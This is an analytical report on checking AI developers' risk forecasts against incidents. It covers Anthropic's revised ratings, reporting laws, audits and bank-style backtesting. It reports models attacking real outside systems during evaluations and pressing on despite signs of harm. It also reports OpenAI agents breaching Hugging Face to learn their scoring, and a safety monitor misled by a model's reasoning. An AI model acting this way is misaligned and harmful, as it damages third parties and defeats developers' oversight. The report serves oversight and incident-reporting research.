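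But Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", The Next Web reported. Under the formula, Anthropic can consistently raise the rating while standing by the argument for the old one. It could believe that the risk is as small as before if the argument is sound, but that the argument is now more likely to be flawed. The incidents are new evidence because they make a flaw more likely, although The Next Web describes the change as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence.

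The company gave no number for either part, and readers can't tell from its general statement about uncertainty which of the eight claims it had come to doubt.

Mowshowitz, who leans towards "medium", argues that "very low" was never tenable, because the risk from engineered misalignment alone is "low" under Claim 8 and the total can't be lower than that. Anthropic uses Claim 8 to justify leaving engineered misalignment out of the analysis, so the headline rating covers only misalignment that arises naturally. This partly answers the objection, since the rating is then consistent with Claim 8, but it covers less than a reader might expect.

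Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and Slack channels and had it check the draft for omissions. Anthropic published the review, which described the higher rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The review also pointed out that a mechanism for keeping evaluation material out of the training data had failed repeatedly. These failures weaken Claim 3, which relies partly on alignment tests, because a model trained on a test may do better on it than in real use. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

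### A configuration error or misalignment

When Anthropic first disclosed the incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures. The models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. On this account, the false premise was that the test environment had no internet access, and the incidents hardly affected the claims about the models' alignment.

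On 9 September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, which had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. It now considered its claims about the models' beliefs too strong. In its new assessment, Anthropic found two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

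The researchers got part of their evidence by rerunning the models from points in the original records, with small changes. Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and had then gained access to a real company's database. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

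Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. An internal research model had stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped in the original incident by luck.

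Anthropic still believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated, and it is probably right. But they also wouldn't have happened if the models had stopped when they saw signs that the targets were real. Blaming only the configuration means ignoring evidence that bears directly on the misalignment claims.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. According to Calvin, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from that claim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

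In August, before this reassessment, Anthropic said that the arguments probably still supported "very low". That statement therefore can't show how the company would rate the old arguments given what it had learned by September. The rating has stayed the same since then. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the misalignment risk for Anthropic's newest model was still "low", and tentatively agreed.

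The table sets four of the August claims beside indicators that Anthropic could have attached to them. The indicators are invented.

| Claim | Possible indicator | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | A behaviour that a system card has already described harms an outside organisation | Anthropic considers the incidents more severe cases of behaviour it had already described |
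| Severe, pervasive, unknown misalignment is very unlikely | Pre-release audits miss serious misbehaviour | The audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe |
| Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm | A monitor fails to flag the record of a real incident | One type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident |
| The list of threats is sufficient | A serious incident matches none of the eight pathways | The attacks on outside systems do not closely match any of them |

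Indicators that would have given a warning are easy to choose once the incidents are known, whereas Anthropic would have had to choose its own before July. Crossing these thresholds wouldn't prove the claims false, since the claims concern catastrophic harm and the damage was much smaller. But for each threshold crossed, the company would have had to explain why the claim still held.

The monitoring result is the most worrying, because it affects more than one premise. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors caught the other main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The same biased reasoning that led to the attack would have caused a safeguard against it to fail. An argument that treats misalignment and monitoring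 failure as independent would underestimate the chance of both occurring together.

Anthropic has since added tests based on these incidents. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This suggests an improvement, but the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so the test can't show what they would do in a real environment.

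In October, Anthropic reported more improper actions on real websites during evaluations, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and carry out examples of interacting with web pages. It found a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip, which a spam filter caught. The instructions had prohibited several sensitive actions but hadn't mentioned submitting forms. The harm was negligible, but the case refuted the premise that the list of prohibited actions was complete. Anthropic then restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked.

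### Eleven months without filters

The August report also showed that a premise of Anthropic's risk assessment for chemical and biological weapons was false, and in this case the company revised an old rating. In May 2025 Anthropic had begun to deploy models with filters that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, however, the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors test and rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access.

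In its February report, published during this period, Anthropic listed its protections for these models, including real-time filters and manual vetting of users exempted from the filters. It judged the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible". But tens of thousands of contractors were in effect exempt, and they had been vetted by outside vendors rather than by Anthropic. Many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that the filters were meant to stop. Anthropic now acknowledges that it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

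A single setting, intended for internal use, had turned off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious traffic, so two safeguards that would be listed as separate layers of protection failed together.

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which contractors deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

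This is decent evidence that there was no widespread misuse, but it is weakest for red-teaming work, where misuse would be hardest to spot. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's questions would have looked like ordinary work. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming conversations, and by the rule of three, finding nothing concerning in 30 is still consistent with up to about a tenth of the 378 being concerning. The review also depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognised dangerous conversations.

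Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, counts this as one of two increases among the company's four ratings, neither of which went above "low". The revision is a good model for correcting a forecast after a harmless incident. The company asked what the rating would have been if it had known the facts, without waiting for an attack or treating the absence of one as proof that the old rating was right.

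The company also concluded more broadly that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which is the second part of Ord's formula in words. One discovered gap makes undiscovered ones more likely, particularly if nobody had been checking for them.

An earlier failure on the same platforms came to light in April, when an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks without filters that block biological content. Nobody took the model itself or reached customer data. In its April risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic had also admitted errors in its own processes. It didn't think they posed significant safety risks for that model, but it considered the standard of rigour insufficient for more capable ones.

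These failures all concern the premise that a safeguard or procedure was operating as described. A regulator could reasonably give any new premise of this sort a fairly high chance of being false until someone has tested it. A simple test would be for Anthropic to regularly send harmless requests, which its filters should block, through every route by which people reach its models. A single request that got through would refute the premise within days instead of months.

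### What METR could check

Outside reviewers can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether the premises are true, or both, depending largely on what they are allowed to see.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's October assessment of the misalignment argument. The reviewers describe their assessment as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions while the company reviewed their text. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says in summary that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

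A review of this kind can expose a gap in the reasoning, but it would be much less likely to reveal that a filter was off, because the reviewers had only the company's own description. If METR had reviewed the February assessment of biological weapons in the same way, it could have agreed that the stated protections justified calling the risk "very low" without learning that they didn't cover the contractor platforms. METR's agreement to investigate the evaluation incidents is broader. For an initial eight weeks, it gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

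METR also had much greater access for its November assessment of automated research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the August report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models covered in the report was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automated research. Anthropic had said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

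METR challenged the premise with measurements, not an incident, and could do so because the threshold was numerical. The "low" rating stood because Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning, so crossing it doesn't mean the danger has arrived. According to Mowshowitz, METR has since estimated that AI speeds up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerns a later model, so it doesn't show whether the August statement was wrong.

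### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's failure in July 2026 was larger. From 11 to 13 July, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

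OpenAI had not published a probability for such an event, so the breach can't count against one. Its earlier statements were about capabilities and safeguards. In February, as a precaution, it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, and by July it had not classed any model as "Critical". The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework required safeguards against severe harm before deployment for models at "High", and also during development for models at "Critical".

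The breach is compatible with a "High" rating, which covers models that can automate entire cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is debatable whether the breach shows a "Critical" capability, which includes devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had not assigned Hugging Face as a target, but people could disagree about how new the attack was and how well defended Hugging Face was.

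The premise that the agents were isolated was clearly false, since they could reach both the outside world and one another. The breach also casts doubt on the reasoning behind the framework's two levels. If a model that OpenAI has not rated "Critical" can do serious damage to another company during a test, waiting until deployment to require safeguards is too late. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

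An incident at one developer can also refute a premise that another relies on. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's threat model focuses on intentional harm, whereas most of the harm at OpenAI was a side effect of what the agents were trying to do. That harm included corruption of OpenAI's training pipeline, which could distort safety research even if no model intended to sabotage it. If he is right, the events at OpenAI are evidence against Anthropic's claim that its list of threats is sufficient.

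### Whether an evaluation counts as deployment

Developers can object that none of these evaluations tests a forecast about released models. Anthropic's models were running without their usual safeguards and following instructions to carry out a cyberattack, and the company later found that the cyber filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents. Counting such attacks as failed forecasts could also discourage developers from running realistic tests, so everyone would know less about the risks.

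When a model breaks into a company's database, the company suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. Developers often run their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A forecast that covers only customers' use could therefore be accurate but leave out a large part of the danger. Incidents during evaluations also test premises that a forecast for released models may rely on, such as the assumption that the model will stop when it sees that it could harm outsiders.

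Whether an incident in a developer's own evaluations counts against its risk assessment depends partly on what the developer claimed. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the company's activities as a whole, including models that it uses only internally, so incidents in its own evaluations fall within their scope. These incidents are not the catastrophes that the reports rate, but the company can't dismiss them because they happened in an evaluation. If a developer forecasts only the risk from a released product, an incident in an evaluation with safeguards off should not count as an outcome of that forecast, but it can still count against a premise behind it.

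Arden based its 1% forecast on two attempted break-ins a year, a one-in-ten chance that each would succeed, and a 5% chance that a successful one would do $10 million of damage. Suppose its model attacks an outside company during an evaluation with the safeguards off. The forecast doesn't cover this event, and the event isn't evidence about whether the safeguards stop nine attempts in ten. But if the investigation shows that the model ignores signs that a target is real, Arden may have to raise its estimate of attempts in ordinary use. If it raises the estimate to ten a year, the forecast rises to about 5%, even if the safeguards work as well as Arden said.

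How far to raise that estimate is debatable. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but it is another premise, and the company's pre-release tests had not shown that the model would behave this way in evaluations. The reassurance that filters would have blocked the attacks also depends on the filters being on, and Anthropic's biological filters had been off on one set of platforms for eleven months before the company noticed.

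## Which incidents a regulator gets to see

To test a forecast against outcomes, a regulator needs a count of incidents and a measure of exposure, and the developer usually holds both. If the developer fails to detect or report most of its incidents, a forecast that was far too low can look accurate.

### Incidents that never reach the count

Suppose Arden also forecasts that its agents will wipe a customer's data about once a year, but the true figure is five. Arden notices 40% of these cases, which is two, and reports half of those. The regulator therefore sees one incident a year, which matches the forecast.

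If such incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of exactly one in a year is 37% when the true rate is one and 3.4% when it is five. For a regulator who assumes that developers report every incident, this report therefore favours Arden's forecast over the higher rate by a factor of about 11. But if the regulator knows that only a fifth of incidents are reported, it will expect 0.2 reports a year if the forecast is right and one if the true rate is five. The same report then favours the higher rate by a factor of about 2.2.

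Poor detection also makes years without a reported incident less informative. If only a fifth of serious incidents are detected, a report is still ten times as probable at a true risk of 10% as at Arden's 1%. But a year without a report has a probability of 98% at the higher risk and 99.8% at the lower one, so it is only weak evidence for the lower risk. It would take about 127 such years to offset one reported incident, compared with about 25 if every serious incident were detected.

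The regulator rarely knows what fraction of incidents is reported, and that fraction can change. If Arden improved its monitoring and reported 80% of the wiped-data cases, its reports would rise from one a year to four, although its agents were no more dangerous than before. Comparisons between developers have the same problem. A competitor that had two such incidents a year and reported 90% of them would average 1.8 reports a year, and would look worse than Arden did with one report.

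### Anthropic's searches

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity evaluations, and within a day it had found three break-ins among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

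The AI agent Anthropic had used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, first scanning them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then having Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

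Anthropic later extended the search to tests in which it had deliberately given models internet access. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it still found nothing as severe and then started looking for milder cases. Anthropic found several, including the invented police tip and 20 incomplete visa applications that a model submitted through the State Department's live website.

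These searches show that at least four serious break-ins happened. They are also fairly good evidence that there were not many similar break-ins that left obvious traces in the same records. It is harder to say how many incidents the large search could have missed. It found all four known incidents again, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents still has a 5% chance of catching four out of four. These four were also unusually easy to look for, because they came from evaluations built by the same outside partner and Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

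A regulator could estimate the number of undiscovered incidents by comparing two searches, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose one search finds eight incidents and another finds six, including four that the first also found. The second search found half of the first search's incidents, so its six are probably about half of the total, which would be 12. The two searches found ten different incidents between them, so about two remain undiscovered.

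This calculation works only if the searches' mistakes are independent. Anthropic's large search followed from the earlier one, and both relied on AI. Mythos 5's reasoning had led one type of monitor to treat a real environment as simulated, so two AI reviewers might well miss the same incident for the same reason. That would make the estimate too low.

A search also can't find what the records don't contain. The Next Web points out that the lapse in Anthropic's biological filters also stopped the recording of flagged messages, so anyone looking for them later had to go back to the raw transcripts. If Anthropic had deleted those transcripts, it could not have checked for misuse. The records Anthropic lists for its large search come mainly from testing and training, so the result is weak evidence about how its models behave when customers use them.

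The transcripts don't provide a meaningful rate either. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. A forecast of one break-in per million runs would look much too low by the first calculation and far too high by the second. The right denominator is the number of runs in which someone had told a model to attack a target and the model could reach the internet. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably don't meet both conditions.

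### Late discoveries

| Event | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| Earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic found first | April | 24 July | 27 July |
| OpenAI agent's access to Services Australia data | June | August | Mid-September |
| Claude's invented police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

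A regulator that checked a forecast for the first half of 2026 on 30 June would have counted none of these. Regulators should therefore wait before scoring a forecast, and be willing to change the score later. Insurers have a similar problem with accidents that nobody has claimed for yet, and they set money aside for an estimated number of them.

People also count incidents in different ways. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of a company that sells security products, reports that four developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026. The author counts over 80 but doesn't list them. The two totals could differ this much even if the developers concealed nothing. Anthropic counted four runs that attacked the same company as one incident, and the 20 visa applications could reasonably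 count as one incident, two or twenty. The forecast therefore has to define in advance what counts as one incident.

### State and European reporting duties

The law requires developers to report only some of these events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

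The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident
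- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). The law's wording suggests why. There is no sign that the breach injured anyone or did damage approaching $1 billion, which leaves only the fourth category. The agents got around OpenAI's controls by exploiting a software flaw, which isn't necessarily deception. The officials would also have had to conclude that the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It arguably did, since hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for, during a test of hacking, not deception.

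Arden's incident caused $10 million in damage, a hundredth of the damage threshold. Arden would not have to report it in California unless it hurt someone or involved deceiving Arden. A regulator that relied on these reports might never learn that the event Arden gave a 1% chance had happened.

The European Union's code of practice covers less extreme harms. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory that learns that its model was involved in a serious incident must file an initial report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. More detailed reports follow.

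The code also links incidents to the developer's earlier risk assessment. Each signatory writes a report on its model that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and describes foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. It has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code's examples of such grounds include serious incidents and near misses involving the same model or a similar one. Another company's incident can therefore oblige a developer to reconsider its own assessment, but the developer initially decides whether the incident was relevant enough.

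New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. As in California and the EU, the deadline depends on what the developer knows, so a developer that never looks for incidents may never have to report one. The OpenAI agent reached Australian government data in June, but even a 72-hour limit would not have started until August.

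### The federal process

The United States has no federal law requiring developers to report safety incidents, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* noted in November 2026. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines.

The government began to build a reporting process after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October. The White House's new task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies they must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. The task force called this a national security obligation, but its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force isn't a regulator, so it is unclear what would happen to a company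 that ignored it.

At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, said it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force has 120 days from its creation on 4 October to make recommendations, so its deadline is about 1 February 2027.

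On 16 October, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the definitions. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise either its operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task or the arrangements for human oversight. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

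These definitions cover much more than California's. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The visa applications appear to qualify, although they did no damage.

But the federal definition excludes actions that an attacker causes, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. If a criminal tricked Arden's agent into a break-in that did $10 million of damage, the event would have to be counted under Arden's forecast but would not primarily be a control incident under the federal practices. Reports gathered under one definition can't be used to test a forecast that uses another, unless they describe each event in enough detail for someone to reclassify it.

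### Why looking harder can hurt a developer

After Anthropic searched its records and published the results, Congress investigated it and the police criticised it. A competitor that had the same incidents but never searched for them would have avoided both. If incidents also count against a developer's forecasts, the competitor's forecasts would also look more accurate than Anthropic's.

A plaintiff or prosecutor can also use a detailed report against the company that wrote it. Hoefer notes that such a report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. The same details help other developers prevent the next incident.

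Some invented figures illustrate how strong the incentive to conceal an incident might be. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost Arden $50 million in lost sales and new restrictions. If Arden conceals it, there is a 20% chance of discovery, in which case Arden loses the same $50 million and pays a fine. Concealment is then cheaper on average unless the fine exceeds $200 million, but SB 53 caps the fine for failing to report at $1 million per violation. If the chance of discovery rose to 80%, a fine of $12.5 million would be enough to remove the advantage of concealment. If the chance stayed at 20% but the law protected companies that reported promptly, so that a report cost Arden only $10 million, reporting would cost no more on average than concealment, even without a fine.

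A company's managers may report an incident because they think they should, or because they expect an employee to reveal it. But a regulator can't easily tell such a company from one that is hiding incidents, since both may report very few.

### Protected reporting

American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which runs a confidential reporting system for the aviation regulator, the FAA. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

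GovAI recommends trialling something similar for AI, with legal protection for early and candid reports. The government may already be moving in this direction. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent, claims that the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, but the details are unconfirmed.

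After OpenAI's late notice about Services Australia, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The recommendations include considering mandatory notification within set times and a criminal offence for developers whose model does harm because they failed to take reasonable measures. The offence might encourage better precautions, but it would also give a developer that had taken poor precautions a strong reason not to report the harm.

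Protected reporting works better for discovering new kinds of failure than for testing forecasts. The reports to NASA are voluntary, so a rise in their number may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report. Anonymity is also harder to provide for AI, because there are only a few frontier developers, compared with thousands of pilots, and people would quickly guess whose agents had broken into a well-known company. Even if anonymity were possible, a regulator testing Arden's forecast would need to know which incidents were Arden's.

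A partial solution is to protect a developer from fines and lawsuits over an incident that it reports promptly, but still count the incident against its forecast. This gives the developer less reason to hide incidents, but some reason remains if a bad forecasting record leads to restrictions on its next model.

### Independent investigation

GovAI argues that authorities should require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those that occur during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

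GovAI also notes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already require reports. It takes this as a sign of gaps in the rules, but the evidence is weak on its own because authorities may hold confidential reports that the public never sees. California's exclusion of the Hugging Face breach is much stronger evidence of such gaps.

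An investigation can uncover more than the incident that prompted it. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it was assembling transcripts for METR. METR's agreement also covers transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents, so METR can look for other incidents. But Anthropic made the agreement voluntarily, after it had found the first incidents itself. If investigations begin only when a company reports an incident, a company can avoid them by not reporting.

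Regular audits would partly fix this. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, the task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, says the government shouldn't just wait for companies to report on their own work, and suggests that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, the companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027. The audits' usefulness for testing forecasts will depend on whether auditors can search for incidents themselves or only read the company's summary.

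In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own risk management but gives government bodies power to verify their claims. They want California to build up its capacity for outside assessment, decide how officials should sort incoming reports, and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The first two depend on the third, because officials can't sort or verify reports that the law doesn't require anyone to send.

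### Auditing logs and exposure

Auditors need records that the company can't quietly edit and the model can't influence. A transcript contains the model's account of what it was doing, while a network log shows which outside systems its machine contacted. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the evaluations that went wrong, and who was responsible for reviewing them. The office complained that Anthropic had not answered the same question in August.

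The federal practices call for tamper-resistant logs and the preservation of evidence. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they also suggest planting decoys that no legitimate task would touch, so that an agent reveals itself when it strays outside its limits. GovAI wants rules on which data developers must keep and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Tracing matters because a victim who finds an intruder in its systems may not know that the intruder was an AI agent, let alone whose it was.

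An auditor could also estimate what share of incidents a developer's searches find by adding invented incidents to its logs. If Arden's search found eight out of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 64%. Even this rough estimate would be better than assuming the search finds every incident. The estimate would be too high if the invented incidents were easier to spot than real ones, which is likely when the auditor doesn't know what a new kind of failure looks like.

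The developer should report exposure on the same schedule as incidents, including for months without incidents. For Arden this would mean agent-hours for each model version, broken down by type of task and by whether the safeguards were running. None of GovAI's seven main recommendations includes this, but without it a regulator can't tell a safer model from one that is used less. Exposure figures are easy to inflate. If Arden added 90 million idle hours to 10 million hours of real work, its incident rate would appear to fall by 90%. An auditor could check the reported hours against billing records and computing costs.

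### Penalties for concealment

Fining developers for every incident encourages them to hide incidents, so a regulator that depends on their reports should reserve its heaviest penalties for deliberate concealment, destruction of logs and unjustified delays in reporting. These penalties have to be large compared with what the developer gains by staying silent, and people inside and outside the company need a realistic chance of exposing what it hides.

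Such penalties don't apply to a developer that avoids finding out about incidents. It has concealed nothing, and under most reporting rules the time limit starts only when it learns of an incident. The law would have to require a minimum amount of searching, such as a quarterly scan of all agent logs with an auditor's test cases mixed in. Arden would then break the law by skipping a scan, even if there was nothing to find.

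## Tests that a less informed regulator can run

Bank supervisors have tested banks' own risk forecasts since the 1990s. Each day, a bank's model produces a *value-at-risk*, a limit that the day's trading loss should stay within 99% of the time. The bank has to hold capital in proportion to this limit, so it saves money by setting the limit too low. The supervisor compares each day's limit with the actual result and counts the breaches, so it needs only two numbers a day and doesn't have to know how the bank arrived at the limit.

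### The traffic-light test

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced this test in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Under this framework, supervisors count breaches over the latest 250 trading days, about a year, and repeat the count every quarter. An accurate model produces 2.5 breaches a year on average. The bank's capital requirement is roughly its risk measure times a multiplier, which rises with the number of breaches.

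| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier at present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Yellow (now "amber") | 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| | 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| | 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| | 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| | 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The committee used three zones because no single threshold works well. If supervisors rejected every model with at least one breach, they would reject 91.9% of accurate models. If they rejected only models with at least seven, they would reject just 1.4% of accurate models but accept 37.5% of models whose limits hold on 97% of days. The next table gives the chances that a model leaves the green zone and that it reaches the red zone. The figures follow from the error rates in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which are calculated on the assumption that breaches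 on different days are independent.

| How often the limit really holds | Chance of 5 or more breaches | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 56.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 87.2% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 97.3% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 80.5% |

The committee describes the chance of accepting an inaccurate model in the green zone as small, which is true if the model has five times as many breaches as it should, but the chance is 43.9% if it has twice as many. A bank with a perfectly accurate model has a 68% chance of at least one year outside the green zone over ten separate years.

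The committee meant the higher multipliers to correct the bank's estimate. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that the limit holds 98% of the time. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the bank would have to raise that limit by about 14% for it to hold 99% of the time. Raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 has nearly the same effect.

Even so, the multiplier alone doesn't make understatement unprofitable. Under the same assumption, a bank whose limits hold on 97% of days has set them about 19% too low. Its breaches raise its average multiplier to about 3.63, compared with 3.05 for an accurate bank, so it still holds about 4% less capital. A bank that halved its limits would almost certainly be in the red zone every year, but its multiplier would rise only to 4, and it would hold about a third less capital. To deter understatement on that scale, supervisors also need their powers to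 investigate the bank and forbid it to use its model.

### Who has to explain the breaches

In the green zone, nobody has to justify the model. In the yellow zone, the 1996 rule puts the burden of proof on the bank, so the supervisor should normally raise the multiplier unless the bank shows that its model is fundamentally sound. In the red zone, the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty and raises the multiplier automatically. The committee allowed an exception only in extraordinary circumstances, such as an abrupt market change that causes many breaches at once for the same reason.

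The Basel Committee sorted the possible explanations into four classes:

- The model lacks basic integrity, for example because the bank recorded a foreign office's positions wrongly or divided by 250 instead of 225. The higher multiplier should apply, and in severe cases the supervisor should consider forbidding the model.
- The model measures some risks too roughly. All models do this to some extent, but the higher multiplier should apply if this bank's model does it more than others.
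- The bank had bad luck, or markets moved further or in different combinations than the model had predicted. Some breaches of this kind are normal.
- The bank's positions changed during the day, after it had calculated the limit. The model may be sound, but the supervisor should still consider the higher multiplier.

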